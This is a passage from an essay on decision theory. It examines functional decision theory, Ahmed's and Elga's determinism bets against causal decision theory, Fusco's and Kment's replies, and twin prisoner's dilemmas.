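*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, builds on the idea that one program determines both acts. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a computation that may run in several places. For each possible output, she works out what would follow if the computation gave that output wherever it runs, and she picks the output with the best results. If the twins' shared program outputs "cooperate", each twin gets $1,000,000, so FDT recommends cooperating. It also recommends one-boxing when the predictor runs a model of the player's reasoning. But a lesion that causes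 cancer doesn't run anyone's reasoning, so FDT holds the lesion fixed and recommends smoking. This argument doesn't rely on the smoker noticing her own craving.

The main objection is that FDT depends on facts about whether two systems run the same computation, and those facts may not exist. A machine that always cooperates will match you if you cooperate, but it isn't running your computation. It is harder to say whether a program is running your computation if another engineer wrote it and it reaches your answers by a different method. A Newcomb predictor who looks only at where players were born and what they studied may be right 77 per cent of the time without modelling their reasoning. FDT needs a rule for such cases and an account of what would follow if a fixed program gave a different output. Exact copies avoid the first difficulty, so the twins are the best case for the theory.

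### A bet that CDT says to lose

Arif Ahmed devised a problem in which the agent's choice is tied to the distant past instead of to a copy. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day ten million years BC, together with the laws of nature, determines that Suzie now takes Bet 2. She is certain that the past and the laws determine everything she does, and that she is free to take either bet. So she knows that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

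Her choice has no effect on the distant past, so CDT uses the same credence x in P for both bets. Since P is true exactly when she takes Bet 2, x is also her option-credence in Bet 2. For CDT, Bet 1 is worth 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10 dollars. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever x is, so CDT recommends a bet that she is certain to lose. EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1.

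CDT reaches this result through Lewis's account of what would have happened if Suzie had chosen differently. That account keeps the past fixed and imagines a "small miracle", a breach of the laws just before her choice. Suppose she actually takes Bet 2. In the imagined world where she takes Bet 1 instead, the ancient past is unchanged, so P is still true and Bet 1 pays $10. But nobody ever collects that $10, because collecting it would require a breach of the actual laws.

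Ahmed's other case is a bet on the laws themselves. In Elga's version (*Confession of a causal decision theorist*, 2021), D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature without exceptions. Your evidence favours D. You can raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right, which is worth 1. It seems obvious that you should endorse D.

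Lewis's account again leads CDT to the opposite advice. If D is false, assume that it would have stayed false whatever you did. The possibilities are then:

| | Value of endorsing D | Value of denying D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and you are going to endorse it | 1 | 1 |
| D is true and you are going to deny it | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 0 | 1 |

The surprising entry is the 1 for denying D in the first row. If D is true and you are going to endorse it, then the past and D together entail that you will endorse it. If you had denied it, the past would have been the same, so D would have been false and your denial correct. By the same reasoning, in the second row, if you had endorsed D, it would have been false and you would have been wrong.

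Let your credence in D be 0.95, and let r be your credence that you will endorse it, whether or not it is true. Endorsing D is then worth 0.95r, and denying it is worth 0.95r + 0.05. So under CDT you should deny D whatever the value of r, even though you are 95 per cent sure that D is true.

### Why holding everything fixed fails

A causalist might respond that when we imagine a different choice, we should hold the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly. Cian Dorr defends this account of conditionals about different choices. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that the account would give Ahmed's preferred advice about his bets, but that Ahmed objects to basing decisions on non-causal dependence.

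Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* constructs a bet that raises the same problem for Dorr's account. Suzie's payoffs are the same, but the proposition now specifies the actual state of the world yesterday and is true if the laws, applied to that state, require her to take Bet 2. If the laws don't vary with her choice, neither does the truth of that proposition, and Bet 1 again looks better by $9.

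Elga shows that the problem is general. He adds a second decision with the same credences and the same two acts, but in which you care about different things. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 if you keep your hand down. Since H is about the past, this decision has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and a two-boxer should keep her hand down.

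Suppose, however, that D is 90 per cent likely whether or not you raise your hand. If D is true and you raise your hand, H is true, so H must be at least 90 per cent likely on the supposition that you raise it. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H is false, so H can be at most 10 per cent likely on that supposition. You therefore can't hold your credences in both D and H fixed across the two suppositions.

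Elga's proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging its outcomes, weighted by their credences on the supposition that you take it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT all fit this description. Write the supposed credences as follows:

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

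1. You should endorse D in the first decision only if a is greater than d + f.
2. Let the large prize in the second decision be M and the small one T. You should keep your hand down only if Md + T is greater than M(a + b).
3. A two-boxer thinks this holds however small T is compared with M, so a + b can't be greater than d. Therefore a is at most d − b.
4. Steps 1 and 3 together imply that d + f is less than d − b, so b + f is less than 0. No credence is negative, so this is impossible.

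A causalist must therefore deny an apparently obvious truth about the bet on D, give up two-boxing when the prize depends on H, stop valuing options in the usual way, or deny that these are genuine decisions.

### Fusco's defence

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) rejects the assumption that you use the same credences in both decisions. You may start with the same credences, but learning what the prizes are can change what you expect to do, and therefore what you believe about the past.

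Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A nearly perfect predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that she would leave. If the woman is 75 per cent confident that she will stay, CDT values staying at $7.50 and leaving at $3.75. As she becomes more confident that she will stay, CDT favours staying by a larger margin. In a second problem, a predictor has paid $20 into the woman's bank account if she foresaw that the woman would stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus either way. Leaving is $5 better whatever the woman believes, so she becomes confident that she will leave. By the time she acts, her credence that she will stay is different in the two problems.

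Similarly, Fusco argues, you can become confident that you will raise your hand when you bet on D, and that you will keep it down when the prize depends on H. Elga's proof then doesn't apply, because it requires a single set of credences. If you face both decisions at once, the prizes combine into a new problem. With $1,000 for keeping your hand down and $2,000 for a correct bet on D, you can reasonably raise your hand. If the correct bet pays only $100, you should keep it down.

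Fusco has found a real assumption in the proof, but dropping it doesn't seem to be enough. Leaning towards an act changes r, and on Lewis's account denying D stays 0.05 ahead whatever r is. Elga also proves that no method of supposing an option can hold both D and H fixed while D is more likely than not, and this also applies to the credences you end up with. Fusco therefore needs a reason to hold the laws fixed in one decision and the past fixed in the other, but she deliberately says very little about how supposing an act should change your credences. Her defence also doesn't solve Suzie's problem, since Bet 1 is $9 better at every credence.

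Other causalists represent the options differently. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either allowing impossible worlds, where the actual laws and past hold but the agent does something they rule out, or describing the problem in terms that keep referring to the actual laws. *Decision-making under determinism* considers treating an option as an intervention that replaces one act with another. The laws themselves might specify the result of such an intervention, so endorsing a true law would still count as being right. These proposals help with the bet on D, but Kment argues that methods of this kind still rank Bet 1 higher in Suzie's case unless causalists add a separate fix.

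Joyce instead thinks that if D is true, you aren't really making a decision, because one of your apparent options is impossible. He concludes that you should compare your options only on the assumption that D is false. This supports taking Bet 1 in a version of the case where Suzie isn't certain of determinism.

Kment replies that the past might determine what you do by determining that you make a genuine decision to do it. He also describes a choice between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning implies that even someone who is almost sure of determinism should ignore the possibility that it is true and choose the second bet for the sake of $1, which is very hard to accept.

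### Kment's mixture of EDT and CDT

Kment thinks causalists have misunderstood why causes matter. On his view, an agent assessing an option should hold fixed every fact that she is certain of and that her decision doesn't affect, including facts about the laws. Suzie is certain that the laws guarantee that P is false if she takes Bet 1 and true if she takes Bet 2, but she isn't certain of P itself. So she should hold the guarantee fixed and take Bet 2.

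He also argues that you should assess each option on the assumption that the facts outside your influence allow it. This leads to a weighted average:

value of A = w × (EDT value of A if those facts determine your act) + (1 − w) × (CDT value of A if they don't).

The weight w is your credence that those facts determine whether you do A, on the assumption that they allow A. You should follow EDT if you are certain that they determine your act, and CDT if you are certain that they don't.

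In one of Kment's Newcomb examples, the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and the player's credence that the million is there is 0.5. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If w is the same for both options, one-boxing has the higher value once w exceeds about 0.001. So a two-boxer who adopts Kment's theory has to be almost certain that the past and the laws don't determine what she does.

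The weights also depend on the player's option-credences. Suppose she gives determinism a credence of 0.5 and thinks she is 10 per cent likely to one-box whether or not determinism is true. The weight for one-boxing is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09, and the weight for two-boxing is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 0.47. If the past did determine her act, it would probably require two-boxing, so assuming that the past allows one-boxing counts against determinism.

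This can produce odd advice. In another example, you are 70 per cent confident in a deterministic law L, but you think the past and L would probably make you deny it. The probabilities are 0.6 that L is true and you must deny it, 0.1 that L is true and you must endorse it, and 0.3 that L is false and you can do either. Given that you can endorse L, the probability that it is true is 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4. Given that you can deny L, the probability that it is false is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. Kment therefore tells you to bet against L, which he finds plausible on reflection. But the advice depends on your being unlikely to endorse L, even though your choice is no evidence about whether L is true.

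Critics also object to a sudden jump in the theory. If the past gives one of the player's acts a chance of 0.9999 without determining it, Kment agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. If the past determines her act, he agrees with EDT that she should take one. He answers that the values depend on credences that jump in the same way, since only determinism makes one act incompatible with the past. This explains the jump's source, but it is still hard to see why the last 0.0001 of chance should be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

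### Whether a determined agent can do otherwise

If the past and the laws require Suzie to take Bet 2, one can argue that she can't take Bet 1, because she would have to change the past or the laws, which nobody can do. *Compatibilists*, who think that people can be free in a deterministic world, reject this argument. On Schwarz's account of ability, she can take Bet 1 because she would take it if her beliefs and desires were suitably different. On the view Lewis defended in 1981, she can do something that she would do only if a law had been broken beforehand. This ability isn't a power to break laws, as the ability to run faster than light would be.

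Compatibilists still disagree about what would have been different if she had taken Bet 1. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes the seemingly conflicting intuitions that no law would have been violated and that the universe would have begun in the same way. Gallow tries to preserve both, but the page expresses doubt that he succeeds.

To show that Suzie is able to take Bet 1, we need only imagine her wanting something different, whether a small miracle or a slightly different past gave her the new desire. The source of the desire greatly affects her winnings, though, because P is about the past. So the world we imagine to show that she can take Bet 1 need not be the one we use to work out what Bet 1 would pay. A causalist who uses Lewis's small miracle for both needs a separate argument for using it to work out the winnings.

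In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher argues that choice isn't futile in a deterministic world, even though nobody can alter the future. A choice is futile if the outcome would be the same whatever you chose, which is what Hieronymi means by an impervious outcome. A chess program's code and the position on the board may determine its next move, but they do so by making the program compare the possible moves. If the program skipped the comparison because its move was already determined, it would play worse. Someone who reasons "my act is determined, so there is nothing to decide" makes the same error, because deciding is part of how the past leads to the act.

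*Decisions are not about changing the world* draws a more radical conclusion from determinism. It compares a person making a decision to a passenger turning a fake steering wheel while new scenery comes into view. On this view, deciding is finding out which possible world is actual, even though it feels like changing the world. To solve a decision problem, we should list the possible worlds and see in which ones the agent does well. For the twins there are only two, one where both get $1,000,000 and one where both get $1,000.

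An agent does often learn something about the world by choosing. But her reasons also help to produce her act, whereas a passenger sees the same scenery whether or not he thinks about where he would like to go. One commenter pointed out that real cars have real steering wheels, and that we readily say a driverless car decided something when we ask why it crashed. The post itself suggests that the twins would probably cooperate after reading it, so its argument would help cause their choice.

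Listing worlds doesn't settle how to weigh them either. In the post's smoking lesion problem, smoking is worth $1,000, avoiding fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000, and the lesion raises the risk of cancer from 1 to 99 per cent. The post says that smokers have the higher expected value, but this is true only if they are at most about 0.1 percentage points more likely than non-smokers to have the lesion. If smoking is stronger evidence of the lesion than that, EDT and CDT disagree again.

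### Already settled, or independent of the choice

The confusion claim doesn't explain the disagreement over the twins or Suzie. Both sides can agree that either act is open to Suzie, and changing her option-credence never changes which act CDT prefers. EDT relies on conditional credences of 1, such as her credence that P is true given that she takes Bet 2. The confusion appears only in side arguments, such as the claim that a determined agent has nothing to decide.

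Causalists argue that a person who cooperates because her copy will do the same mistakes evidence of the copy's act for a cause of it. Some talk of "controlling" the past does invite that reading, but the argument for cooperating doesn't depend on that mistake. Someone can accept that her button has no effect on the other room and still prefer the only outcome her situation allows that includes a million dollars.

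Their opponents reply that causalists confuse "already settled" with "the same whichever I choose". The ancient past is settled and nothing Suzie does will affect it, but it doesn't follow that she can reasonably expect the same past whichever bet she takes, since under the laws she accepts, each bet goes with a different past. A causalist who argues only that P is already true or already false therefore needs another premise. The causalist can add that only an act's effects count in its favour, but the two sides disagree about that principle.

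Nozick imagines a friend who sees into the opaque box and hopes that the player takes both boxes. In the standard Newcomb problem, a few two-boxers do win both prizes. By contrast, suppose Suzie has a friend who knows that P is true. He might hope that she takes Bet 1 and wins $10. But if he knows what P means, he also knows that she will take Bet 2, and his hope could come true only if the laws failed. The twins' friend is in the same position if he sees the copy cooperate and hopes that you defect. These friends' hopes are a much weaker reason for choosing than those of Nozick's friend, so CDT is harder to defend here than in the standard problem.

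The copy may also be slightly imperfect. If it wears a red hat and you wear a blue one, your acts will probably still match. They might be less likely to match if only you see a light indicating that your copy has already chosen, because some people reason differently once they think the other person's act is over. Suppose the acts match 90 per cent of the time, whichever you choose. Then some defectors do collect $1,001,000, and EDT and CDT disagree exactly as they do about Newcomb's problem. Someone who cooperates with a perfect copy but takes both boxes when the predictor is 90 per cent accurate has to say at what accuracy between 90 and 100 per cent she would change her mind. A single mismatch in a million seems too little to reverse a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000.
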